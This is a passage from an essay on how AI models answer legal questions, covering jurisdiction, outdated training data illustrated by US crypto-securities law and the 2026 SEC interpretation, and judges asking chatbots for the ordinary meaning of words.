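Asking for the location adds a turn to the conversation, but this is worthwhile when the answer depends heavily on the place. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have told their models to ask when a request is unclear. Repeated questions are tiresome, though, and a newcomer may not know which level of government makes the rule, so a question about the user's city is easier to answer than one about their "jurisdiction".

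Asking users a question can also make them less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Those who first answered two questions about their preferences felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the response and accepted more responses that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered. If legal questions work the same way, a user who has just answered "Sydney" may assume the model has the law of New South Wales right.

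When the user doesn't name a country, the model can begin with a scope statement, a sentence that gives the place, date, law and purpose the answer is for. This takes only a few seconds to read if the model's assumption is right, but if it is wrong the user has to notice and ask again, so the statement has to come first and name the place. An answer that gives American rules and ends with "Laws vary by country" leaves the user to work out which country's rules they are.

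Outlining several jurisdictions spares the user a question but gives them more to read, most of it about places where they don't live. Someone in Honduras or New Zealand may not find their country listed, given the preference for larger places. The model may also attach a rule to the wrong country. When Yang and colleagues asked models to match each conclusion to its jurisdiction, Claude Opus 4.8 got the whole set right 86.9% of the time, compared with 43.7% for GPT-5.6. Some of GPT-5.6's errors may come from the format of the task, since it scored 98.1% when it could choose among complete sets of conclusions. An outline works best when the user is comparing places, or when two or three examples show why the location matters.

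The remedies also work together. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. It rejects both an answer that states one deadline for everyone and a flat refusal to discuss housing law. The recommended answer offers to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs, and asks for the location and the date of notice before giving a deadline. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a screen layout with a similar aim that keeps the current answer visible in one column while clarifying questions appear in the other. The user gets something useful at once and can decide whether a more precise answer is worth the effort.

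Suppose a driver writes in Chinese that an app has closed their account, mentions a 1099 (the form US businesses use to report payments to contractors), and asks about unemployment benefits. A good answer, in Chinese, would be: "Your 1099 suggests that you work in the United States, so I'll answer for the US. Contractors usually can't claim unemployment benefits, but each state has its own test for who is a contractor, and getting a 1099 doesn't make you one. Which state do you work in?"

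## When the law changes after training: tokens as securities

A model may identify the right country and still describe an outdated version of its law. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, but people keep using it for months or years afterwards. US law on crypto tokens shows how much can change in that time. The legal test for whether a token sale is a securities sale dates from 1946. In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, replaced its guidance on that question and proposed new rules, while a bill on the subject stalled in the Senate.

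### The Howey test

US securities law covers "investment contracts" as well as shares and bonds. The Supreme Court defined the term in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). A Florida company sold strips of citrus grove, and most buyers also signed a service contract under which the company tended the trees and paid them a share of the profits. The Court held that the company was selling securities and not only land, because the buyers relied on it to make money for them.

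Under the Howey test, an investment contract exists when someone invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others. Courts usually find a common enterprise where a promoter pools investors' money and the investors' fortunes rise and fall together. The efforts must be managerial and affect whether the venture succeeds, so clerical work does not count.

Suppose a company, Attic, plans a network on which people rent out spare disk space and customers pay for storage in Attic tokens. In 2024, before the network exists, Attic sells $10 million of tokens to pay its engineers. In its white paper, the document that describes the project to buyers, Attic gives a timetable and predicts that the tokens will rise in value once customers need them. This sale appears to meet every element of the test, because buyers put in money, all their tokens depend on one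 project, and any profit will come from the engineers' work.

By 2026 the network works, and Attic has announced it has done everything it promised. People now trade the tokens with strangers on an exchange. A buyer can use them for storage straight away and has no unfinished promise to rely on, so one element is probably missing, even if the buyer hopes the price will rise. The case would be harder if Attic's founders kept promising upgrades to make the tokens more valuable. The tokens are identical in all these cases, so a model cannot answer the question by examining the software alone.

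### Staff guidance and two conflicting rulings

In April 2019 the SEC's staff published a framework for applying the Howey test to digital assets. It listed dozens of features that made an expectation of profit more or less likely. These included whether a promoter was still responsible for developing the network and whether holders could already use the token for its intended purpose. The framework was staff guidance, so it did not bind the courts or the SEC's commissioners.

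In July 2023, two judges of the same federal trial court in New York disagreed about how securities law applies to tokens that a company sells through an exchange. In the first ruling, *SEC v. Ripple Labs*, Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple's direct sales of the token XRP to institutions were investment contracts, because those buyers knew they were paying Ripple and would have expected it to use the money to raise XRP's value. She held that Ripple's sales on exchanges were not investment contracts, because buyers there could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to a stranger. She also held that XRP itself was not an investment contract, and she did not rule on trades between people unconnected with Ripple.

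Eighteen days later, in *SEC v. Terraform Labs*, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the distinction between institutions and exchange buyers because he found nothing in *Howey* that made the manner of sale decisive. Terraform had issued a token that was meant to stay at one dollar but collapsed in 2022. According to the SEC, Terraform had promoted its tokens to everyone, and people who bought on an exchange had just as much reason as institutions to expect profits from its work. Rakoff had to assume at that stage that the SEC's allegations were true, but in December 2023, after reviewing the evidence, he ruled that Terraform had sold unregistered securities.

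The two judges disagreed less than many headlines suggested. Rakoff accepted that some of Terraform's tokens, on their own, might not have been investment contracts. He and Torres differed over whether a company's promises still matter when someone buys on an exchange without knowing who the seller is. If Attic had sold tokens that way in 2024, securities law would probably have applied to the sale under Rakoff's reasoning but not under Torres's. Neither ruling binds other judges. Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals in August 2025, so the appeals court never chose between the two approaches in that case.

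### The interpretation of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the SEC issued an interpretation, *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets*, jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets. The interpretation took effect six days later and superseded the 2019 framework. It sorts tokens into five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Examples | Is the token itself a security? |
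|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | A token whose value comes from the operation of a working network and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, Ether, XRP | No |
| Digital collectible | A token that people collect or enjoy, such as artwork or a meme coin | CryptoPunks, WIF | No, but selling fractions of one may involve a security |
| Digital tool | A token with a practical function, such as a ticket or membership | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
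| Stablecoin | A token designed to hold a steady value against something such as the dollar | Dollar-backed payment tokens | It depends on the token |
| Digital security | An ordinary security that someone records on a crypto network | Tokenized shares | Yes |

Some tokens fit more than one category and others may fit none. The agencies note that Fan Tokens, which sports clubs offer to supporters, could be collectibles or tools. A meme coin with no function can become a digital commodity if it later gains a function on a working network.

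The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, excludes payment stablecoins from the definition of a security if an approved issuer creates them. The exclusion takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest. An AI system's answer about whether one of these coins is a security may need to change by then, even if no agency or court makes another decision.

The interpretation's central idea is that a token is separate from the deal in which someone sells it. Attic tokens, like citrus groves, can be the subject of an investment contract without becoming securities themselves. The agencies cite earlier cases in which sellers offered investment contracts involving beavers, chinchillas and receipts for Scotch whisky.

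This separation explains how the March interpretation could list LBC as a digital commodity even though a federal judge in New Hampshire held in 2022 that the company LBRY had sold its LBC tokens as unregistered securities. The judge ruled on how LBRY had sold the tokens, whereas the SEC classified the tokens as they stood in 2026. A model that retrieved only one of these documents could easily give the wrong answer to a question about the other.

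According to the interpretation, an investment contract arises when an issuer persuades people to invest by promising to do essential managerial work from which they would reasonably expect to profit. The promise has to reach buyers by the time of the offer or sale, through a channel such as the issuer's website, white paper or official social media account. An Attic fan's forum post predicting huge profits does not count unless Attic authorised it. A detailed plan with milestones, staff and funding is more likely to create a reasonable expectation of profit than vague enthusiasm is. Attic's 2024 white paper would probably be enough.

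An investment contract can end when the issuer keeps its promises, as the issuer itself defined them. If Attic promised to make its network "decentralised", the SEC would apply Attic's definition of that word, even if others in the industry define it differently. A contract can also end when buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer to do the promised work, for example if Attic publicly abandons the project or years pass without any sign of progress.

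After either kind of ending, securities law does not apply to trades in the tokens unless the issuer makes new promises that create a new contract. The earlier sale still has legal consequences. If Attic needed to register its 2024 offering and did not, buyers can still have claims against it even though the network now works. Abandoning the project does not remove liability for fraud either.

Before the contract ends, resales on an exchange can still be securities transactions if buyers would reasonably connect the issuer's promises with the token. This is closer to Rakoff's view than to Torres's. *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026), a memo from the law firm Chapman, describes the interpretation as acknowledging a judicial consensus. That is fair for the point that a token is not itself an investment contract, but the two New York judges disagreed about sales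 on exchanges.

Because the SEC emphasizes detailed promises, a company that publishes a timetable and budget is more likely to come under securities law than one that makes only vague promises. Buyers may know less about the second company, however, and need more protection. The SEC reasons that vague promises give people no reasonable basis for expecting profits from the company's work. This fits the wording of the Howey test, but it may leave people who believed those promises without the protection of securities law.

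The SEC has promised to follow the interpretation, including when it decides whom to sue, but it acknowledges that the interpretation does not replace the Howey test, which is binding precedent. The interpretation therefore counts as guidance in the order of deference used for drones, and after *Loper Bright* a court may well read the statute differently.

SEC staff have since applied the interpretation to individual tokens. In one letter, they agreed that Canton Coin was a digital commodity, relying on the applicant's statements that the coin's value came from the operation of its network and that no central party controlled it. The letter is also guidance, and it depends on those statements being true. It also shows why a model should not treat the examples in the March interpretation as a complete list.

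### Proposed rules and a stalled bill

On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed a set of rules for token offerings that are investment contracts. The SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets*, a fact sheet on the proposal, describes two exemptions from the usual duty to register:

- A startup exemption would let an issuer raise up to $5 million over as long as four years, with public filings at the start and end.
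- A fundraising exemption would allow up to $20 million in twelve months, or up to $75 million if the issuer also provides audited financial statements.

Both exemptions would require issuers to disclose information to investors, and the rules against fraud would still apply. States could no longer require separate registration of these offerings. A company that wanted to raise Attic's $10 million in one year would exceed the startup limit but could use the lower tier of the fundraising exemption.

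The proposal also contains a safe harbor for tokens whose issuers have finished or permanently stopped their promised work. An issuer would certify this and explain why it was true in a public filing, which Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) identifies as Form TR. The SEC would then treat the investment contract as over. Under the March interpretation, buyers instead have to judge from the issuer's conduct and announcements whether the contract has ended.

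The proposal would not replace the Howey test. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that it leaves "investment contract" undefined, so people would still need the test to tell whether a token sale involves one. Comments on the proposal were due on 20 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). The SEC may still change the proposal before adopting it.

Congress has been considering a broader law, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), which would divide oversight of crypto markets between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed its version in July 2025. Supporters hoped the president would sign the bill by 4 July 2026, but *CLARITY Act Stalls* (Mathew, 2026) reported that disputes over ethics, decentralised finance and interest on stablecoins kept them short of the 60 votes they needed in the Senate.

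On 15 September, a Senate motion to end debate on whether to take up the CLARITY Act failed, 49 to 50. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) notes that senators did not vote separately on the bill's rules against market manipulation. It would therefore be misleading to write that the Senate rejected those rules, and wrong to write that the bill became law. The current text has until 3 January 2027 to advance. In EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026), the head of one crypto company predicts a much longer delay.

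Meanwhile, the agencies can keep writing rules without Congress, though PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) warns financial firms that later administrations, courts or legislation could change those rules. The SEC introduced an "innovation exemption" for tokenized securities in September, and in December its chair, Paul Atkins, said staff should begin formal rulemaking in the coming months, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026). The SEC has not yet proposed a rule. The plan also concerns assets that are plainly securities, so it would not change the answer for Attic.

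The items have different legal weight, and a model should say which kind it is relying on.

| Item | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Howey* | 1946 | Binding on lower federal courts |
| SEC staff framework | April 2019 | Guidance, superseded in March 2026 |
| *Ripple* and *Terraform* | July 2023 | Binding on the parties; persuasive for other courts |
| SEC and CFTC interpretation | 17 March 2026 | Guidance |
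| Letter on Canton Coin | After the interpretation | Staff guidance on the facts in the letter |
| Regulation Crypto Assets | 18 August 2026 | Proposed |
| CLARITY Act | 15 September 2026 | Failed procedural vote; not law |

### Three training cutoffs

A model whose training ended in 2022 would probably present the 2019 staff framework as the SEC's current guidance. Its training data would include the SEC's lawsuit against Ripple but not the outcome, so it might warn a user that XRP itself could turn out to be a security, although the SEC now lists XRP as a digital commodity.

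The training data of a model with a late 2024 cutoff would include both New York rulings. Its answers would still present the staff framework as current and would probably describe Ripple's case as on appeal. They would also tend to predict lawsuits from the SEC, which has since changed its approach.

The training data of a model trained up to June 2026 would include the March interpretation but not Regulation Crypto Assets or the failed Senate vote. The model's answers might describe the CLARITY Act as about to become law, because the data would also include coverage of the July target. Its answers about the law in force would be much more accurate, because the August proposal and the September vote didn't change anyone's obligations. All three models should get the Howey test right.

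The stated cutoff can also make a model's knowledge look more recent than it is. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) estimated which version of a changing source, such as a Wikipedia article, a model had learned best. That version was often much older than the stated cutoff suggested, partly because recent collections of web pages contain many old copies. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh et al., 2024) found a similar lag using questions whose answers change from year to year. Models with data from 2022 often gave answers that had been correct around 2019. Models are prone to give outdated answers about crypto law too, because lawyers spent seven years writing about the staff framework and have had less than nine months to write about its replacement.

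### Whether models notice that law has changed

Recent experiments on court decisions suggest that access to legal documents helps but does not solve the problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering, using more than 200 legal questions. The tools gave false answers, or answers that their cited sources did not support, between 17% and 33% of the time. In one example, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022. The percentages cover every kind of hallucination, so they do not show how often the tools missed an overruling.

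*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision overruled the earlier one. Models did worse on older cases than on modern ones and often relied on superficial clues. They correctly answered simple questions about whether an earlier case can overrule a later one, but in open-ended tasks they sometimes described one doing so.

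Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones probably make fewer of these errors. The studies concern court decisions, and courts often say openly when they overrule a precedent. Agencies can announce changes less prominently. The SEC mentions in a footnote that the March interpretation supersedes the 2019 framework, and a model that reads only the opening pages of the release could miss it.

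### Search and its failures

The obvious remedy for an old cutoff is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and gives the model the pages it finds. A model with search could learn of the failed Senate vote within minutes. But a search engine ranks pages by how well they match the question, so a 2021 article about whether XRP is a security can rank highly even though it predates later developments.

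Recent pages can mislead too. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, labels the March interpretation "Final rule; interpretation; guidance". AI Analytics, a database of agency rules, files it under "final-rule". An AI-written summary of *CFTC Staff Issues FAQs Concerning Registrant and Registered Entity Activities* (2026) describes the interpretation as a "binding regulatory framework" that classifies 16 tokens. A model that relied on that summary would mistake guidance for law and miss Algorand and LBC, which the SEC classifies as digital commodities in a footnote to its main list of 16.

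The date on a page may differ from the date of the event it describes. EconoTimes published its article about the September vote on 9 November, so a model could wrongly report a second vote in November. A proposed rule can also look current for years after the agency has adopted or withdrawn it. The SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) page is headed "Proposed Rule", but an excerpt that begins further down might omit the heading.

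A model can avoid many of these errors if, after finding a rule, it searches again for anything that later replaced, blocked or amended it. For the 2019 framework, it could start by searching for the title together with "superseded". The model should then open the official document and read what the agency wrote about its legal effect, because labels and summaries often leave that out. If the official text is unavailable, the model should say that it is relying on someone else's account.

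### Putting a date on the answer

The date in an answer should be the date when the model's information about the law was last current. If the model can search, that is normally the day of the conversation. Otherwise, it is the training cutoff, or somewhat earlier if the model's knowledge of the subject seems thin for the final months. For a model without search whose training data ends in June, "as of December 2026" would be false even if that is the current date.

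A warning that the law may have changed is more useful if it names what was undecided when the model's training ended. The June 2026 model could write, "When my information ended, the CLARITY Act was still before the Senate, so it's worth checking whether it has passed." The user then knows what to search for. A general warning applies to nearly every answer, and people soon learn to skip it. The model still has to give the date its information ends, because a specific warning can't cover events that nobody expected in June.

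The date of the user's transaction also matters. Someone who bought Attic tokens in 2024 to fund the network may have rights that a buyer in December 2026 does not. The model should apply the Howey test to the facts at the time of each sale, using the best current understanding of the law. It should not assume that guidance issued in 2026 made an earlier unregistered sale lawful.

Even an up-to-date answer about US law would be wrong for a buyer in the European Union, which does not use the Howey test. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied in full since 30 December 2024 and generally covers tokens that are not already financial instruments, such as shares, under other EU laws. Issuers offering these tokens to the public usually have to publish a white paper. Tokens that give access to a service already in operation are exempt, unless the issuer has announced plans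 to have them traded. Whether a network is already working can therefore matter in the EU too, but under a different rule and with different consequences.

Suppose a user in the United States sends a model with search the white paper and recent announcements for Attic, and asks, "Is this token a security?" A good answer would be: "As of 5 December 2026, an Attic token bought on an exchange today is probably not a security under US federal law, because the network works and Attic has announced that it finished the work it promised. This answer follows the SEC's March 2026 interpretation, which courts do not have to accept. Attic's 2024 sale to fund the network was probably a securities offering, so your position may be different if you bought then. When did you buy yours?"

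## Asking a model what a word ordinarily means

When a document doesn't define a disputed word, a court has to work out what it means in everyday speech. In the wedding-drone case, the judge took the meaning of "aircraft" from a dictionary. Since 2024, a few US judges have also asked chatbots about disputed words and facts and published the replies.

### What the judges asked

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's back garden. He dug a pit, laid drains, built retaining walls and topped them with a wooden cap. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued Snell. Snell's liability insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping", which the policy did not define, and the insurer refused to defend him. A district judge consulted dictionaries and agreed with the insurer.

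On appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom spent hours on the word "landscaping." In a separate opinion in the Eleventh Circuit's *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), he explained that dictionaries gave him no single criterion for it. Garden lights wouldn't count if landscaping had to be natural. If it had to improve how a place looks, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement, which he had once done himself and considered landscaping. The trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him in photographs, but he couldn't explain why.

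One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The reply described altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, such as by adding paths, fences or water features. Newsom and his clerk also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT's answer was that it could be. Google's chatbot gave a similar definition but was less definite about the trampoline. Newsom later decided that only the general question was appropriate, because judges should use a chatbot like a dictionary and apply the meaning to the facts themselves.

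The court ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. It relied on Snell's insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the policy. Snell had answered "No" when the application asked whether he built or erected recreational equipment.

Newsom tried again in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter but never touched him. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber's victim was "physically restrained". Newsom knew of no dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning, ten times each in fresh conversations. The 30 replies varied in length and examples, but all centred on bodily contact, devices or barriers.

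That matched Newsom's view that pointing a gun is not physical restraint. But his court had read the phrase more broadly in earlier rulings, so he joined his colleagues in upholding the longer sentence and urged the full court to reconsider those rulings. The definitions also left some room for argument, because several of Claude's replies included blocking someone's path or confining them to a space, and the sentencing judge had found that the gun kept the cashier where he was standing.

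In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia's highest local court reversed a woman's conviction for animal cruelty because it found too little evidence that her dog had suffered in a parked car on a hot day. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that everyone knows about the danger of hot cars. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98°F (about 37°C) with the windows slightly open is harmful, and the reply was a clear yes. When he described the facts of an earlier case, about a dog left out in the cold, the reply was that it depended. He took the contrast as some support for his view.

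However, Deahl had asked whether the heat was harmful, not whether people generally know that it is. ChatGPT can also answer questions about obscure chemistry, so a correct reply is poor evidence that a fact is common knowledge.

### The case for asking a chatbot

Newsom's main argument is that models should be able to predict how people use words because they learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, was trained on 400 to 500 billion words. Merriam-Webster's editors work from a database of a little over 70 million words.

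He also thinks models can help with phrases that dictionaries leave out. Judges usually look up each word in a phrase and combine the definitions, which works for "physically restrained" but not for "white noise". A chatbot can interpret a phrase as a whole and use the surrounding words to tell whether "bat" means the animal or the baseball equipment.

Another attraction is that Newsom's questions to the chatbots were free, whereas he calls surveys of the public wildly impractical. He also prefers chatbots to corpus linguistics, in which researchers count how people use a word in a large collection of texts. Critics object that the people who assemble the collection have too much discretion. Judges who use dictionaries can likewise pick a convenient definition, and they rarely explain the choice. Newsom published all his questions and the replies, and recommends that other judges do the same.

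In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which Newsom cites, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already argued for using models to interpret contracts. They recommend trying several wordings and reporting the range of results. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), part of their argument is that a model need not be perfectly accurate if it is harder to misuse than the tools judges already have.

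Newsom proposes using chatbots to supplement dictionaries, and he accepts that they sometimes invent facts. Lawyers are still considering the idea. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, published in Colorado Lawyer in August 2026, told practitioners that chatbot definitions may influence how courts read insurance policies.

### Changing the wording of the question

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. They used 138 short insurance disputes, each with a policy definition and a loss. In one, a policy covers car accessories while they are in the car, and an accident damages the driver's satellite navigation system. The researchers asked whether the driver was covered, "considering just how 'accessory' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English".

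The study tested 15 models on every dispute, using nine wordings for each. Some wordings reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asked whether a driver was *not* covered. Others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose between lettered options. The facts and the disputed word stayed the same, so the conclusion should have too.

The models rarely reached the same conclusion when the question was reworded: their conclusions matched across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. Asking one version of Llama to agree that the person was covered, rather than that the person was not, changed how often it concluded "covered" by 46 percentage points. Some of the smaller models hardly responded to the facts. With the plainest wording, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 disputes.

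The figure of nine out of 2,070 understates how well the best model did. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the models were unanimous only a third of the time.

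Inconsistency matters in court because a lawyer needs only one wording of the question that gives the desired answer. In an earlier exercise, researchers made subtle edits to Newsom's questions and got the opposite conclusions. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, had a model paraphrase each of Arbel and Hoffman's five contract disputes 2,000 times, and found that the answers depended considerably on the paraphrase. Newsom replies that lawyers can already choose the dictionary definitions that suit them, and that disclosing the questions makes manipulation harder. Disclosure helps only if lawyers also include the wordings they tried and dropped.

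Results from newer models partly answer this objection. In 2026 Dawson Petersen and colleagues ran a follow-up on GPT-5 with fewer wordings and new survey answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was relatively consistent when it used "reasoning", working through intermediate steps before answering. Models may still be unstable on whole legal cases, which involve much more than one word.

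### Comparing the answers with a survey

If ordinary meaning is what speakers understand by a word, the natural check is to ask them. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions. The insurance disputes came from a study that did something similar. The study had more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States read the disputes and answer yes, no or "can't decide", and it collected about 30 answers per dispute.

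Purushothama and colleagues compared these answers with the probabilities the models gave to each verdict. They calculated Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered), which runs from −1 to 1. If a model tracked public opinion perfectly, the share of people answering "covered" would be 0.5Δ + 0.5, so a Δ of zero would mean that people were evenly split.

GPT-4 came closest to people's answers, but only with the plainest wording. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in those answers, compared with 52% for the largest Llama model and less than 30% for every other model. The researchers used the survey to choose the best cut-off between GPT-4's two verdicts. With that cut-off, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%.

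GPT-4 made one of its worst errors on a case in which an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's Δ was 0.85, which under the formula predicts that about 93% of people would say she was covered, but only 17% did. The researchers' question directed GPT-4 to the phrase "internal source", which fits a bathtub, while most people probably noticed that paint is not water. The researchers had added that pointer only for the models, so people and models were not answering quite the same question.

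The survey also has sampling error. If 60% of all speakers would answer yes to a question, fewer than half of a sample of 30 would say yes about one time in ten. No model could match every majority in a survey of that size, but sampling error can't explain a miss as large as the one on paint.

Defenders of the practice report similar numbers but compare them with judges' performance. Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* uses real cases in which courts argued about ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople in 78% of these cases, and in 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concludes that models predict what people think a text means as well as judges do, but no better.

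Purushothama and colleagues reply that a tool that is wrong about one time in six, without reliable warning, defeats its purpose. That is a good argument against treating a chatbot as an authority, but a weaker one against consulting it for a second opinion, since the judge may be wrong just as often. However, judges who all consult the same chatbot may repeat the same mistake.

GPT-5's greater consistency did not solve this problem, because its answers still matched people's only imperfectly. A model can give the same wrong answer however someone phrases the question. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) also note in *Speaking of Language* that leading models can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

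### Thirty replies are not thirty people

Newsom was alarmed when Claude gave slightly different answers to the same question. He later saw the variation as a strength, because ordinary people would also define "physically restrained" in different words but with the same core meaning.

A chatbot's answers vary largely because its software picks each word partly at random, and developers can adjust how random it is. Asking one model the same question ten times shows how stable its answer is, but not how many speakers would agree with it.

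Research on a related legal question suggests how far models' answers can differ from people's. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for the "reasonable" amount of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked each model 20 times and also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom judged the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal one. The typical answers were often close, but the spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers varied less. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice nearly every time. The models varied more than people did on a few questions, including how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, where the models' median was 90 days and people's was 10.

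*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found something similar in experiments on negligence, consent and contracts. Models usually got the direction of laypeople's judgments right but exaggerated or understated the size of the effects. A model may therefore correctly predict which way most people lean but not whether they make up 55% or 95% of the public, a difference that matters a great deal when a word is disputed.

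A real survey may also cost less than Newsom assumed. At the rates Patel and colleagues report, paying all 500 participants came to about $700, before the recruitment platform's fees. Writing neutral questions still takes time and expertise, and judges seldom commission research. The parties could commission the survey instead, as they often do in trademark cases.

### What training does to usage

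Newsom's main argument assumes that a chatbot's answer reflects the ordinary writing in its training data. But developers train chatbots further after that stage. One common step is instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. The table shows how often five models in the insurance experiment concluded "covered" before and after this step when given the plainest wording. In 84 of the 138 disputes, most survey participants who took a side answered "covered".

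| Model | "Covered" before instruction tuning | "Covered" after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 80 | 0 |
| Llama-3B | 127 | 53 |
| Llama-1B | 138 | 138 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma-7B | 39 | 131 |

The difference between the two columns does not come from a change in how ordinary speakers use these words. The earlier figures aren't a pure record of usage either, because a model without instruction tuning answers questions poorly. Still, models trained on the same writing can give very different verdicts depending on what a developer does next.

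Using a word is also different from describing how it is used. Most people use "the" correctly but would struggle to explain the rules for it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos argue that Newsom overlooks this distinction. A model may have learned patterns of usage without being able to report them, and the definition it gives may instead come from what other people have written about the word.

In the *Snell* opinion, ChatGPT's definition of landscaping began with "altering the visible features of an area of land". Snell's brief had already quoted Wikipedia, which defined landscaping as activity that "modifies the visible features of an area of land". A judge who counted the two definitions as independent evidence might be counting Wikipedia twice, although the resemblance doesn't prove that ChatGPT's wording came from there.

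James Grimmelmann and colleagues, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), call this kind of problem an epistemic gap, meaning that a fluent, consistent answer does not necessarily measure what people understand. A defender could reply that the source of an answer hardly matters if the answer matches what speakers think. That is fair, but the case for using models then depends entirely on how well their answers match surveys, and so far the match is only moderate.

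### Whose ordinary meaning

Even a perfect survey might not find a single ordinary meaning. When Newsom asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it described only the sled. In parts of the American South, where his court sits, the word can also mean a knitted hat. The most common meaning nationally may be the wrong guide to a contract between two people in Alabama.

Models may also reflect some groups better than others. Newsom worries that people with little internet access contribute less to the training data. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the models' answers about reasonableness were slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, over 44 or more educated. Nobody has shown that these differences carry over to the meanings of words.

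Many US judges look for the meaning a word had when the legislature or the parties adopted the text. Present-day usage is a good enough guide to a recent insurance policy, but it is less helpful for deciding what "contrivance" meant to Congress in 1958.

The method of asking can also change the result. In a 2020 survey of more than 2,800 people, the law professor Kevin Tobia tested judgments about words including "vehicle", the word in Hart's park rule. People who relied on a dictionary definition tended to apply the words to more things than people who relied on their own understanding. Dictionaries therefore have some of the same weaknesses as chatbots, as Newsom points out. A single definition from a dictionary or chatbot also hides disagreement among speakers that a survey would reveal.

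### Is installing a trampoline landscaping?

Someone who asks a chatbot this question usually wants a usable answer. The model can give one by explaining which parts of the job fit common definitions and which are doubtful. It should not write that "most people" would agree, or give a percentage, unless it can cite a real survey, and running the question through the model 30 times would not justify either claim.

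A judge or lawyer may instead need arguments for and against a reading. Schneider and Anastasopoulos think models are probably most useful for this kind of brainstorming, with the judge evaluating the arguments critically. This also leaves the decision with someone who has to give reasons for it.

The model should also consider why the user is asking, since a ticked box on a form mattered more to Snell's claim than the meaning of "landscaping". A good answer would be: "I think some of the work was landscaping. Digging the pit, laying drains and building retaining walls all reshape the land, but assembling the trampoline is harder to call landscaping. That's my reading of the word, not a survey of English speakers, and people may well disagree. If this is about an insurance claim, the policy's definitions or what you wrote on your application could settle it."

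## When legal and social meanings differ: the word "woman"

Courts in Britain and Australia have both appealed to ordinary language in deciding who counts as a woman under discrimination law. The UK Supreme Court held in 2025 that "woman" in Britain's Equality Act does not include trans women (people whose sex at birth was male and who identify or live as women). In 2026 two Australian judges held that a trans woman who had undergone surgery was a woman in the ordinary sense of the word. Neither court relied on a survey of how people use the word.

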